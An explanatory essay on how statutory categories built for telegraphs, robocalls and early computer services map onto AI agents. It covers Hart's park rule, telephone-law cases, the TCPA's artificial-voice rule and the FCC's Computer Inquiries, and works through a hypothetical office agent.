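# How legal categories written for earlier technology apply to AI agents

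## What a legal category does, and what an AI agent is

A statute usually names a class of things, such as "vehicle", "telecommunications service" or "AI system", and attaches duties or exemptions to everything in that class, which is called a statutory category. This works well when the things being classified resemble the ones the drafters had in mind, but new technologies often fit several categories or none. In the United States, telephones, data processing, broadband and internet telephony all caused disputes over how to classify them, some of which lasted for decades.

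AI agents now raise the same problem. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through tools, with limited human review of each step. It can buy goods, write to people and run programs. Many of the laws that might apply to it were written before such software was widely used.

### How a category works

The US Gun Control Act of 1968, for example, defines a manufacturer as someone who makes firearms for sale or distribution. The trigger, meaning the fact that puts someone in the category, is the purpose of selling or distributing. The regulated person is the maker or seller, whose duties are to hold a licence and to use methods that let the government trace the weapons.

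In *Structuring Techlaw*, a study of how law responds to new technology, Crootof and Ard (2021) use the Act to show how a legal category can miss conduct that new technology makes easier. People could always make guns at home, but buying one was cheaper and easier, so Congress had little reason to regulate home production. Someone with a 3D printer can now make a gun from a downloaded file. If the gun is for personal use, the Act's duties do not apply.

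Lawmakers can choose very different facts to trigger a law. Crootof and Ard trace legal uncertainty to new artifacts, new actors and new activities, and triggers fall into much the same groups. The trigger can be a feature of the thing itself, such as its function or the amount of computing used to train it. It can also be a fact about the person, such as a company's revenue, or an act, such as placing a telephone call. The EU's AI Act starts from the thing, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Some proposals would instead regulate the behaviour of the company behind the system.

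### Vehicles in the park

The standard illustration of a category's uncertain edge is an imaginary rule, introduced by the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, that forbids vehicles in a public park. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) wrote that an automobile is plainly a vehicle, but asked whether the rule also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes. He called the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Logic alone cannot settle a doubtful case, so whoever applies the rule has to take responsibility for a decision, and a sound decision depends partly on some idea of what the law ought to be. Hart expected doubtful cases to keep arising, because human "invention and natural processes continually throw up such variants on the familiar".

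In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that an airplane was not a vehicle under a federal law against moving stolen vehicles across state lines. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly took his example from this case.

Hart's critic Lon Fuller replied that even the clear cases depend on purpose. Suppose some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule against vehicles applied without asking what it was for. Schauer agrees that the case is hard but rejects Fuller's explanation. He argues that it is hard only because a truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, whereas nobody would wonder whether the rule prohibited a memorial bed of poppies. Words therefore carry some meaning apart from the rule's purpose, and the two can conflict.

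New technology makes such conflicts more common. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses 2007) adds two inventions to the park. The "bubble car" makes no noise or pollution and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, yet the ban covers it, which makes the rule over-inclusive. The "hover car" is noisy and dirty but flies above the park, so it may escape the ban, which would make the rule under-inclusive.

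A council could avoid both results by banning noise and pollution directly, but Bennett Moses gives two reasons why lawmakers often prefer the cruder rule. First, drivers know whether they are in a car but may not know whether their noise will disturb someone. Second, most rules serve several goals, so a rule that tracks one perfectly may do badly on another, and a legislature often has to compromise.

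One of Bennett Moses's real cases involves the Americans with Disabilities Act, which protects workers with an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity. Genetic testing then made it possible for an employer to reject a healthy person who was likely to fall ill later. The Supreme Court had stressed that the Act uses the present tense, "limits", and Bennett Moses concluded that a person in this position might have no remedy. Congress passed a separate statute on genetic discrimination the following year.

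Poor targeting of this sort is one of four legal problems that Bennett Moses finds after technical change. The other three are that a new activity may need its own law, people may be unsure how an existing law applies, and a rule may outlive the fact that justified it. Careful drafting helps only up to a point, since a council that lists bicycles and roller skates cannot also list what nobody has invented yet. She therefore doubts that "technology-neutral" wording can keep a statute current, and looks to agencies, courts and law reform bodies to do so.

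Crootof and Ard divide the problems into three kinds of uncertainty. Application uncertainty is about whether an existing rule covers a new technology, such as whether a speed limit written for human drivers applies to a self-driving car. Normative uncertainty is about whether the rule should apply, which depends on its purpose. A speed limit that exists because people react slowly may be pointless for a self-driving car, but one that exists to save fuel is as useful as before. Institutional uncertainty is about whether a court, a legislature or an agency should decide.

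They also point out that a new thing can fall under two categories as easily as under none. If one body of law covered houses and another covered boats, a newly invented houseboat could be described as falling under both or neither. People who describe it as an overlap will tend to ask for clearer versions of the existing rules, and people who describe it as a gap will tend to ask for new ones. Companies that want to avoid regulation have a reason to find gaps.

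### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is also a combination of parts, often from different firms. Its core is a model, a program trained on large amounts of data. The model only takes in text or images and produces an output. The surrounding software, which engineers call a harness, gives the model a task, carries out the steps the model proposes, feeds back the results and repeats the cycle until the task is done or a person has to step in. Tools connect the agent to other services, such as email, a web browser or accounting software. Permissions determine which tools and files the agent can use and which steps need a person's approval. Memory keeps earlier conversations and documents available for later steps.

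Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes how an agent's parts work together to handle receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, finds the amount and the vendor, picks an expense category and submits the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill as too high, the agent may ask whether it should look up the company's expense policy before it tries again. Without the tools, the same model could read the receipt but could not submit the claim. Permissions also change what an agent can do without changing the model. A user of Anthropic's Claude products can let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

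*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that an agent's model chooses each step as it goes, so two runs of the same task can take different paths. The result of one step also feeds into the next. Reading a customer file may be harmless if the agent then writes an internal summary, but harmful if it then emails an outsider. Someone who inspects the steps one at a time could miss the difference.

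Researchers disagree about how much the software around a model, called the harness, affects performance. *WildClawBench* (2026), a set of 60 long tasks with real tools, found that changing only the harness moved a single model's score by up to 18 points. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, concludes that evaluators should test the model together with its tools, memory, permissions and control loop, because testing the model alone is not enough to assess a deployed agent.

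Other measurements suggest a larger role for the model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which one model's scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses, while twelve models in a single harness varied by 16.8. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared systems across many benchmarks and found that the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. The 18 points in *WildClawBench* are a maximum, so the results are compatible, and on balance the model seems to be the better guide to how well an agent performs. But these scores measure success at tasks that the agent has the means to attempt. Many legal duties depend on which acts the agent can perform at all, such as buying something, and its tools and permissions determine that, however good the model is.

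Such agents are already in commercial use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) documents 30 of them. Developers released or substantially upgraded 24 of them in 2024 and 2025, according to the Index's website. Agents that operate a web browser typically run with little human intervention mid-task.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic put its Claude model in charge of a small office vending machine. The agent found suppliers and stocked what employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and finished the month at a loss. Anthropic later tried again with better models and a second agent as chief executive. Results improved substantially in Anthropic's own offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a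 PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish, so evaluating it in one workplace evidently did little to predict how it would perform in another.

The law may also treat the same agent differently from place to place and from task to task. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the vast majority of agents share a similar internal design, but an agent's position under EU law depends on the field it works in, the kind of external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect.

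### An office agent over three weeks

Suppose a company of twelve people sells an office agent that runs on another firm's general-purpose model. A customer buys the agent and gives it access to their email, browser and payment card.

In week one the agent buys printer paper. In week two it ranks 200 applicants for a job with the customer. In week three it phones a supplier using a synthetic voice. The model, the seller and the customer stay the same. The job applicants and the supplier have no contract with the seller or the model's developer.

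### Four tests for a way of classifying

Four tests can be used to compare the ways a law might classify something like the office agent. The park rule illustrates each one.

| Test | Question | In the park |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Does the category cover the technology? | The hover car may escape a ban on vehicles |
| Fit | Do the duties suit what the technology does? | The ban keeps out a harmless bubble car |
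| Stability | Does the answer survive courts and elections? | A new council may read "vehicle" differently |
| Updating | Can the rule change without a new statute? | Park officials may have the power to add hover cars to a list |

Reach and fit roughly match the application and normative questions that Crootof and Ard distinguish. Stability and updating concern the institutions that answer these questions and whether their answers last.

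A category can do well on one test at the expense of another. A ban on "any moving object" would have the reach to cover the hover car, but it would fit poorly because it would also cover every pram and football. Stability and updating are also hard to combine. An agency that can reclassify a technology without a new statute can usually reverse that decision after a change of government. A category written into a statute is safer from such reversals, but it is also harder for officials to correct if it turns out to be wrong.

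### Why telecommunications, and where the comparison fails

No AI law is old enough to have a long record of stability or updating, but American telecommunications law has one. Jamison (2026) writes in *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30*, an essay collection he edited, that Congress has significantly amended the Communications Act of 1934 only once, in 1996. The 1996 Act relied on distinctions such as local versus long-distance service, and telecommunications versus information services. Jamison reports that the contributors broadly agree that technology soon made many of these categories outdated.

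They draw opposite lessons for AI. Reed Hundt chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the industry's regulator, when the 1996 Act became law. He wants an expert commission for AI, modelled in part on the FCC. Jamison and Adam Thierer, another contributor, warn against one, and Jamison argues that it would freeze a fast-changing industry. Both sides appeal to this history, so it cannot settle their argument by itself. It is more useful for judging how particular ways of drawing a legal line held up once the technology changed.

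Even there the comparison has limits. Common carriage, the central duty of telephone law, requires a business to serve the public on just, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. This duty matters most to customers who have no other provider, and some American telephone markets were government-protected monopolies for nearly a century. The twelve-person seller of the office agent owns no network, and its customer can buy from someone else. Far fewer firms train the most capable models, so market power may still be a concern at that level. But when an agent ranks job applicants, refusal to serve is not the main worry. The telephone cases are therefore better evidence about the reach, stability and updating of legal categories than about which duties would fit an AI agent.

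The institutions also differ. A single expert agency was the main regulator of American telecommunications, although Jamison points out that courts, antitrust settlements and state regulators also shaped the industry. The EU divides enforcement of its AI Act between national authorities and a central AI Office, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make it harder to tell which of them is responsible. A legal category may work less well when several bodies have to interpret it consistently than when one specialist agency can adjust it as it learns.

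Telecommunications also changed more slowly, at least for most of its history. Sixty-two years passed between the two American statutes. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Two years later, Gardhouse and colleagues were already describing it as a framework that was designed for conventional AI systems and can be ill-suited to agents. A dispute over telephone lines could run for years and still end in a ruling about the same lines, but the seller of an office agent can add a new tool during the first hearing.

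## Reading an old term to cover a new technology

The simplest way to classify a new technology is to decide that a word already in the statute covers it. Nobody has to pass a new law, and the duties attached to the word apply at once. But courts have sometimes given opposite answers to much the same question, as two did with the telephone.

### The telephone and the telegraph

Britain's Telegraph Act of 1869 gave the Postmaster-General a monopoly on transmitting telegrams. The Act defined a telegram as a message sent by telegraph, and "telegraph" included any apparatus for sending messages "by means of electric signals". At the time, the only such apparatus worked by interrupting an electric current to produce clicks in Morse code. The telephone carried a human voice by a new process. When the government claimed that telephones infringed its monopoly, the reply was that the Act could not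 apply to a process unknown when Parliament passed it.

The court rejected that argument in *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London* (1880). Mr Justice Stephen accepted that Parliament had not been thinking of telephones, but concluded that it had used language "embracing future discoveries as to the use of electricity". He also considered the purpose of the telegraph laws. An earlier Act, of 1863, let telegraph companies open streets, hang wires over highways and put posts on roofs, and he thought it would be absurd if those powers depended on how a company sent information along its wires. In 1898, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a minister described the judgment's wording, "the telephone is a telegraph within the meaning of the Acts", as "very wide".

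The American statute, an 1866 Act, let any telegraph company run its lines along the nation's post roads, which by 1884 included all public roads. In return, government messages had priority, the Postmaster General set their price, and the government could later buy the lines. Southern Bell had put up telephone poles in Richmond, Virginia, with the city's permission. The city withdrew that permission in 1894 and then threatened to fine the company $5 to $100 a day for each pole that stayed up without new permission. Southern Bell sued, arguing that it counted as a telegraph company under the 1866 Act and did not need the city's consent. Two lower courts agreed that the Act covered the company.

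The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Richmond v. Southern Bell Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1899), holding that the 1866 Act did not cover telephone companies. Justice Harlan conceded that Congress might have included telephones if it had known about them, and that the policy behind the Act might favour including them. But he thought the question was what Congress had in mind in 1866, and Bell did not make his invention public until 1876. Harlan also quoted an Attorney General's opinion that what the government was to receive in return made little sense for telephones, because nearly all official messages to distant places were in writing. He worried that a telephone company could fill every street with poles against the city's wishes, and wrote that if Congress wished to grant such rights, it should "do so in plain words".

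Southern Bell had relied on the English case, and Harlan fairly answered that it concerned different statutes. Parliament had defined "telegraph" in general terms, while the 1866 Act simply referred to telegraph companies. The stakes also differed, because the English ruling protected a public monopoly, whereas a ruling for Southern Bell would have given a private company rights over city streets. The Court was unwilling to infer such rights from the Act's silence.

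But the wording does not fully explain the different outcomes, since a federal court applying Tennessee law had already held that a right to operate a telegraph included a right to offer telephone service. Stephen and Harlan also asked different questions. Stephen asked what Parliament's words could cover, and Harlan asked what the legislators knew. If a court always asks Harlan's question, almost any later invention will fall outside the statute.

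British judges developed Stephen's approach into a general principle that statutes are "always speaking", meaning that courts apply them to present-day conditions. In *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2002), the Court of Appeal relied on the telephone case to bring cloned embryos under a 1990 Act, even though the Act's definition of an embryo required complete fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. On appeal, in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003), Lord Steyn said that courts should generally read Acts this way, unless an Act is one of the exceptional ones aimed at a particular problem.

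The principle has limits even when the new thing serves the same purpose as the old one. Britain charges no value-added tax on newspapers, and the publisher of *The Times* and *The Sun* argued that this covered the digital editions it sold between 2010 and 2016. A tribunal found that readers regarded the digital and printed editions as fundamentally the same. The publisher still lost in the UK Supreme Court (*News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue*, 2023), because EU law, which governed the tax at the time, required courts to read exemptions strictly and prevented Britain from adding new zero-rated categories after 1975. Digital editions became tax-free only when the government changed the rule in May 2020.

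### Two terms in one robocall law

Congress passed the US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 after widespread anger about telemarketing. Among other things, the Act restricts calls made with an "automatic telephone dialing system", usually called an autodialer, and calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Either one can make a call to a mobile phone unlawful without consent, but only the voice term applies to residential lines. In a case that the National Law Review reported in 2026, a court therefore treated the use of an autodialer as "immaterial" to a claim about a residential line.

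The Telephone Consumer Protection Act defines an autodialer as equipment that can "store or produce" telephone numbers, "using a random or sequential number generator", and then dial them. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court had to decide whether the phrase about the number generator applies to both "store" and "produce" or only to "produce". Facebook had texted Noah Duguid several times to warn that someone had tried to get into an account linked to his number, though he had no account and had never given Facebook his number. Facebook's system sent the texts automatically, but it did not generate numbers randomly or in sequence.

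Duguid argued that the phrase about a number generator applied only to "produce", not to "store", because storing numbers with a generator makes little sense. On that reading, a machine that only stored and dialled numbers would count as an autodialer. Shanor, in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, explains why all nine justices rejected it. Justice Sotomayor wrote that a phrase at the end of a simple list normally applies to everything in the list. She also feared that Duguid's reading would cover virtually every modern mobile phone, exposing ordinary people to liability for using speed dial or automatic replies. Justice Alito agreed with the result but objected to treating a presumption about grammar as a rule.

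Sotomayor acknowledged that number generators, and perhaps the Act itself, might be "senescent", but she left updating the law to Congress. The decision left most modern telemarketing outside the definition of an autodialer. Shanor notes that companies now mainly use systems that target particular customers, which the Act does not ban unless the call also uses an artificial or prerecorded voice.

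The outcome was different for the voice term, which the Act does not define. On November 16, 2023, the FCC opened an inquiry into AI-generated calls. While the inquiry was open, voters in New Hampshire received calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice telling them to skip the state's primary. On February 8, 2024, in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC confirmed that the term covers current AI technologies that generate human voices. It reasoned that these voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them", and it refused to make an exception for software sold as the equivalent of a live agent.

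No one who commented opposed the FCC's conclusion. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had also said that an artificial voice could originate from AI. The law firm Cooley, in *FCC* (2024), reported that most parties saw the FCC's ruling as clarifying the existing rules, so it took effect immediately.

### Effect and mechanism

One explanation for the difference is that "artificial voice" describes what the person answering the phone experiences, while "random or sequential number generator" describes a mechanism. People continue to dislike the same kinds of calls after engineers replace the mechanism. Congress found that residents considered automated calls a nuisance "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". If this explanation is right, lawmakers who want a category to last should define it by the technology's effects on people.

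*DENIED!* (Iryna, 2026) describes a lawsuit over "voicemail drops", a technique that a marketing company promoted for leaving messages. The court let the claim proceed because the complaint plausibly alleged the use of a prerecorded voice. The plaintiff did not have to show that the company had used any particular kind of dialling machine.

However, the FCC's own reasoning does not fit the explanation well, because it relied on the fact that no person was speaking. That concerns how someone makes the call, but it is general enough to cover a tape recorder, a speech synthesiser and an AI model. If the category depended on what the listener noticed, the most convincing voice clones would be the most likely to fall outside it, even though they are dangerous because the listener thinks a person is speaking.

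The British definition of a telegraph is a clearer example of a mechanism-based definition that covered a later technology. It referred to "electric signals", which also included the telephone. The definition lasted because Parliament referred to electricity in general rather than to the instruments then in use. The autodialer definition covers only one way of choosing phone numbers, so a company can fall outside it by choosing them differently.

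The legal result can also differ when the effect is the same. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided a case about a text message from the Republican National Committee with a video attached. The video contained a recorded voice, but the recipient had to press play to hear it. The law firm Troutman's *Ninth Circuit Holds that Texts Are "Calls" Under the TCPA* (2026) explains that the court held that sending the message did not amount to initiating a call using a prerecorded voice. A recipient who plays a recorded voicemail also hears a recording. Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026) adds that the court distinguished the video from a recorded voicemail because the Telephone Consumer Protection Act regulates how someone makes or initiates a call.

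An Illinois court drew a similar distinction in a case about a call placed by a human operator. According to JD Supra's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call*, the plaintiff argued that the Act applied because a recording played partway through. The court held that to "make" a call means to dial, place or initiate it, so a recording introduced later did not count. Yet in 2020 the FCC had held that the Act covered calls in which a live operator selected recorded clips to play, because the caller had initiated the call using a recording. Both kinds of call involve a person and a recording, but they differ in when the recording is introduced.

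The digital newspapers are a counterexample from outside telephone law, since they were taxed differently from the print editions even though readers found the two fundamentally the same. On balance, how general a term is seems to matter more than whether it describes an effect or a mechanism. A term continues to apply if a new technique satisfies it, unless the surrounding words tie it to a narrower act, such as initiating a call.

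General terms can also cover too much, though. Duguid's reading of "autodialer" would have covered modern dialling systems, but also nearly everyone's phone. Under the four tests, it would have improved reach but worsened fit. The voice term largely avoids this problem because ordinary callers speak in their own voices.

### The office agent phones a supplier

The office agent from the previous section phones a supplier using a synthetic voice. It is probably not an autodialer, because it takes the number from the customer's contacts or the supplier's website without using a random or sequential number generator. But under the FCC's ruling, it does use an artificial voice.

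Whether the customer needs consent then depends on the type of phone line the supplier uses. The Act's consent rules cover residential lines, mobile phones and certain special numbers, such as emergency lines and hospital rooms, but not ordinary business landlines. An identical call may therefore require consent if the supplier answers on a mobile phone but not on a business landline, and the agent may be unable to identify which it is calling.

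To call a mobile phone, the caller needs the supplier's "prior express consent" unless the call has an emergency purpose or an exemption applies. The customer could argue that a supplier who gives out a mobile number for orders has agreed to receive calls about them. The FCC requires written consent when a call of this kind contains advertising or telemarketing, but a call to order printer paper contains neither. If the twelve-person company that sells the agent used it to call potential customers, the company would need their written consent and would have to give them a way to opt out.

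The agent should also begin by identifying the business responsible for the call, since the FCC's rules require this of all artificial-voice messages. The FCC described its requirements as applying to outbound calls, so the consent rules should not apply if the supplier phones back and the agent answers.

The exceptions can determine the outcome of a case. Kelley Drye reports that a California court dismissed a claim against a medical group over artificial or prerecorded calls meant for someone else, because the calls had an emergency purpose.

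If no exception applies, the damages add up quickly. A recipient can claim at least $500 for each violation without proving a financial loss. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v McKesson Corp* (2025) gives this figure for faxes, and the Act sets the same minimum for calls. A court can raise the amount to as much as $1,500 per call if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly. For 1,000 unlawful calls, with one violation each, the totals are:

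| Type of violation | Calculation | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 × $500 | $500,000 |
| Willful or knowing, at the maximum | 1,000 × $1,500 | $1,500,000 |

If the Act had only the autodialer term, the same 1,000 calls would probably cost nothing. An agent working through a long contact list could also make 1,000 calls without anyone deciding to make each one.

The duties to get consent and identify the caller make sense for a sales campaign or a cloned voice, but less so for a call to a supplier who would be glad to receive an order from a person or an AI. The FCC recognised that some AI calls may not annoy anyone, but it preferred to let recipients decide. It did not address who initiates a call when an agent chooses to make it, so the customer and the agent's seller could each blame the other.

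### How far the FCC's reading binds the courts

The FCC issued its AI-voice ruling when many courts treated its interpretations of the Act as binding. The Supreme Court changed that in June 2025, in a case about another old term. The Act bans sending unsolicited advertisements to a "telephone facsimile machine". A subsidiary of McKesson Corporation sent such advertisements in 2009 and 2010 to recipients who used traditional fax machines and others who used online fax services. McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates sued on behalf of both groups. During the case, the FCC ruled at another company's request that the ban did not cover online services.

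The lower courts considered themselves bound by that ruling because of the Hobbs Act, which gives anyone who objects to an FCC order sixty days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. The appeals court has exclusive power to "determine the validity" of the order, and no one had challenged the fax ruling in time.

The Supreme Court held, six to three, that district courts could still interpret the law for themselves. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that a court can disagree with an agency's reading in a particular case without declaring the agency's order invalid. The court should give the agency's view "appropriate respect" but need not follow it. He also thought it would be unfair to bind companies that did not exist during the sixty days allowed for a challenge. A business that started selling AI voice agents in 2025 would be one of them, because the deadline to challenge the AI-voice ruling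 passed in April 2024. Justice Kagan, dissenting, argued that a court cannot find an order legally wrong without determining its validity.

The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp.* (2025) explains that the FCC's order can now stay in force while a court applies a conflicting interpretation to the dispute in front of it. The comment connects this to *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that ended judges' duty to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. In 2019 the Supreme Court had called the same Hobbs Act question "difficult to answer" and sent an earlier case back without resolving it.

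The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) lets people sue over repeated "telephone calls" to numbers on the national do-not-call list. Courts already disagree about whether text messages count, so the same message can support a lawsuit in one state but not in another. A court in Georgia decided in February 2026 that texts do not count, according to Hogan Lovells' *District courts increasingly divided on whether the TCPA allows do-not-call claims*. Two months later, an Arizona court allowed a claim by a man who alleged that he had received 350 marketing texts. That court relied on binding Ninth Circuit precedent, according to Orrick's *Court rejects argument that Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not cover text* (2026).

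The FCC's AI-voice ruling is probably safer than its more contested readings. "Artificial voice" naturally describes speech that no person is producing, and the Ninth Circuit had associated the term with AI before the FCC did. But the residential-line provision refers to using a voice "to deliver a message", and the seller of a conversational agent could argue that its product holds a discussion instead. The 2026 rulings on recordings and texts apply to that argument only by analogy, because none involved an AI agent talking with the person it had called.

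The fast route that the FCC took in 2024 is therefore less secure than it looked. The agency can still reinterpret an old term within weeks, but each district court may reconsider that interpretation. Companies that rely on a favourable interpretation also face this risk. The FCC had interpreted the law in McKesson's favour on online faxes, but the Supreme Court still sent the case back for a judge to decide whether the FCC was right.

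## Basic and enhanced services: drawing the line by function

An agency can also write new categories instead of stretching the meaning of an old word. The Communications Act of 1934 did not mention computers, so when companies began joining computers to telephone lines in the 1960s, the FCC had to invent a way to classify the resulting services. Its first attempt lasted less than ten years, but its second, in 1980, became the basis of American law on internet services.

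One of the disputes behind the first attempt involved a stock price service. Samet (1978), in *Computers and Communications*, describes Telequote III, which the Bunker Ramo Corporation used to send stock prices to its customers over lines rented from Western Union. Its successor, Telequote IV, also let customers send each other orders, which Bunker Ramo's computer stored and then passed on. Western Union refused to supply lines for Telequote IV, arguing that Bunker Ramo was now reselling communications, which only a common carrier could do. Bunker Ramo withdrew the service, so the FCC never ruled on it.

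### Computer I and the hybrid services

In November 1966 the FCC opened the inquiry now known as Computer I, which it decided in March 1971 by four votes to three. Telephone companies owned large computers to handle calls at busy times and wanted to sell the spare capacity. The FCC worried about cross-subsidy: a carrier might charge its telephone customers, who had no other provider, for the costs of its computing business and then undercut computing firms. But the FCC considered the computing market competitive and did not want to regulate it, so it needed a line between communications and data processing.

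The Second Circuit's *GTE Service Corporation and GTE Data Services Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (1973) sets out the rules for separating data processing from communications. Data processing meant using a computer for operations such as storing, retrieving, sorting, merging and calculating data. Message-switching, which counted as communications, meant sending messages under a computer's control while "the content of the message remains unaltered". A service that combined the two was a hybrid, and its status depended on which part was incidental to the other. The Telequote IV service would therefore have been data processing if its main purpose was to supply prices, and communications if it was to carry orders.

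A carrier could sell data processing only through a separate company with its own accounts, officers, staff and computers. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, could not do even that, because a 1956 antitrust settlement confined it to regulated services.

The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld most of these rules but struck down two. One stopped carriers from buying data processing from their own affiliates, and the other stopped the affiliates from using the carrier's name. Both aimed to protect competition in data processing, and the court held that the FCC had no authority to protect a market it had chosen not to regulate. An agency that leaves an activity outside its categories may therefore struggle to address problems there later.

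### The Dataspeed 40/4

Computer I assumed that processing took place in a large central computer and that customers had only simple terminals. In 1975 AT&T proposed to market the Dataspeed 40/4, a set of small machines with a keyboard, a printer and a screen. Judge Feinberg (1978), in *International Business Machines Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, explained that the Dataspeed was hard to classify because it did more than a teletypewriter, letting users store, check and correct a message before sending it, but less than a computer, since it did not alter the substance of what they typed.

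If the Dataspeed counted as data processing, AT&T could not sell it. The head of the FCC's Common Carrier Bureau decided against AT&T in March 1976, and the commissioners then overruled him. They pointed out that the rules defined data processing as "the use of a computer" and distinguished a "central computer" from "remote customer terminals". In their view, a device for reaching a central computer was communications equipment. IBM and two trade associations challenged the decision in court, warning that carriers would go on to sell terminals that were effectively computers.

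Feinberg upheld the decision, largely because courts defer to an agency that is applying its own rules. But the FCC had conceded that the question was close and that a change in the machine's functions might change the answer. Its chairman called the decision "a conclusion of transitory import", and it gave companies very little guidance for designing new terminals.

The delay also left customers without the Dataspeed from 1975 to 1977 while the FCC decided how to classify it, as Judge Tamm (1982) observed in *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Federal Communications Commission*. By 1978, according to Samet, there was no longer any discernible difference between communications terminals and computer terminals. The telephone companies' newest switches were computers that could process data as well as connect calls.

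### Computer II: classifying the service

The FCC had begun a second inquiry, Computer II, in 1976, and widened it because of the Dataspeed. In 1980 the FCC replaced the old categories with basic service and enhanced service.

Basic service is the offering of "a pure transmission capability". The path must be "virtually transparent in terms of its interaction with customer supplied information", so what comes out is what the customer put in. Every other service is enhanced. The FCC described three kinds of enhanced service, any one of which was enough:

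- computer processing that acts on the "format, content, code, protocol or similar aspects" of what the subscriber transmits
- giving the subscriber "additional, different, or restructured information"
- "subscriber interaction with stored information"

AT&T's Dial It service, which let people phone a number to hear sports scores, was enhanced because the caller was retrieving stored information.

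*The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (Cannon, 2003) summarises the change as a move from dividing up the technology to dividing up the services. A telephone switch may do a lot of computing to connect a call, but the customer is still buying basic service if the words arrive as spoken. If the same switch plays a recording of last night's scores, the customer is buying enhanced service. The FCC no longer had to classify the machine or decide which of two purposes was the main one.

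The FCC still had to decide how to treat services that mixed communications and processing. According to Tamm's opinion, it saw only two options, regulating all of them as common carriage or regulating none. It chose to regulate none. It found the market "truly competitive" and feared that regulating only some services would bring back the case-by-case rulings of Computer I. It also argued that companies selling enhanced services tailored them to particular customers, whereas a common carrier offers to serve everyone alike. The court accepted this reasoning. It also held that the FCC could leave some common carrier services unregulated if it could not feasibly separate them from the rest, but called this approval "very narrow".

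The FCC treated equipment the same way. It stopped regulating prices for any equipment on the customer's premises, from basic telephones to computer terminals, and made carriers sell it separately from transmission. This removed the need to decide whether a device like the Dataspeed was a computer.

At least one of the people who wrote the 1980 decision did not expect it to last. In Marcus Spectrum's *Net neutrality*, a former FCC official who worked on the wording recalls that an early draft began "with an air of finality we now decide". He pointed out to his colleague that the first inquiry had failed because of technological change nobody had anticipated.

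### Keeping carriers honest

A definition alone would not stop a telephone monopoly from favouring its own enhanced services. The FCC therefore made AT&T sell enhanced services and customer equipment through a separate subsidiary. Other carriers could sell enhanced services directly, but they had to keep separate accounts and charge themselves the published rate for the basic service they used.

The FCC classified a service as basic or enhanced by what it did, but used a carrier's market power to decide whether the carrier needed a separate subsidiary. It considered the carrier's control of local exchanges, its ability to cross-subsidise, its research and manufacturing, and whether it could afford to enter the market through a separate company. At first the FCC also applied the requirement to GTE, another large telephone company. It exempted GTE when it reconsidered the decision later in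 1980, after hearing more about the company's resources.

Something similar could happen with the office agent if the firm that supplies its model also sold a competing agent. A rule like the one for smaller carriers would make that firm charge its own agent business what it charges everyone else. The case for such a rule would be weaker if the office agent's seller could easily switch to another model.

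After the break-up of AT&T in 1984, the local Bell companies also had to use separate subsidiaries. In Computer III, which began in the mid-1980s, the FCC decided that it could prevent the same abuses without them. Cannon's *Where Internet Service Providers and Telephone Companies Compete* describes the two main replacements. A Bell company that wanted to sell an enhanced service had to publish a plan showing that competitors would get equivalent connections, covering matters such as installation, repair and resale. Under the second requirement, called open network architecture, the Bell companies had to break their networks into basic elements that any enhanced service provider could buy.

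The Ninth Circuit threw out the open network rules, and the FCC issued an interim order holding the companies to their approved plans while it considered how to respond. When Cannon wrote his guide in 2001, some of these proceedings were still open, 35 years after the first inquiry. By then a Bell company could choose between a separate subsidiary and the Computer III safeguards. The FCC had revised the duties several times without changing its 1980 definitions of basic and enhanced service or having to reclassify anything.

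### Hard cases

Most services were easy to classify. An ordinary phone call was basic, and a database that customers searched over a phone line was enhanced. The difficult cases were mostly services that processed information in order to deliver it.

One example is protocol conversion, in which a network translates between computers that follow different rules for sending and receiving data. The definition of enhanced service mentions protocols explicitly, and the FCC confirmed in a 1992 order that Computer II had treated protocol processing as enhanced, although customers may think of it as transmission because the message means the same at both ends. A carrier that needed a subsidiary for enhanced services therefore could not simply build the translation into its network. The FCC later relaxed this rule by treating a conversion as basic if the network reversed it before the data reached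 the other end.

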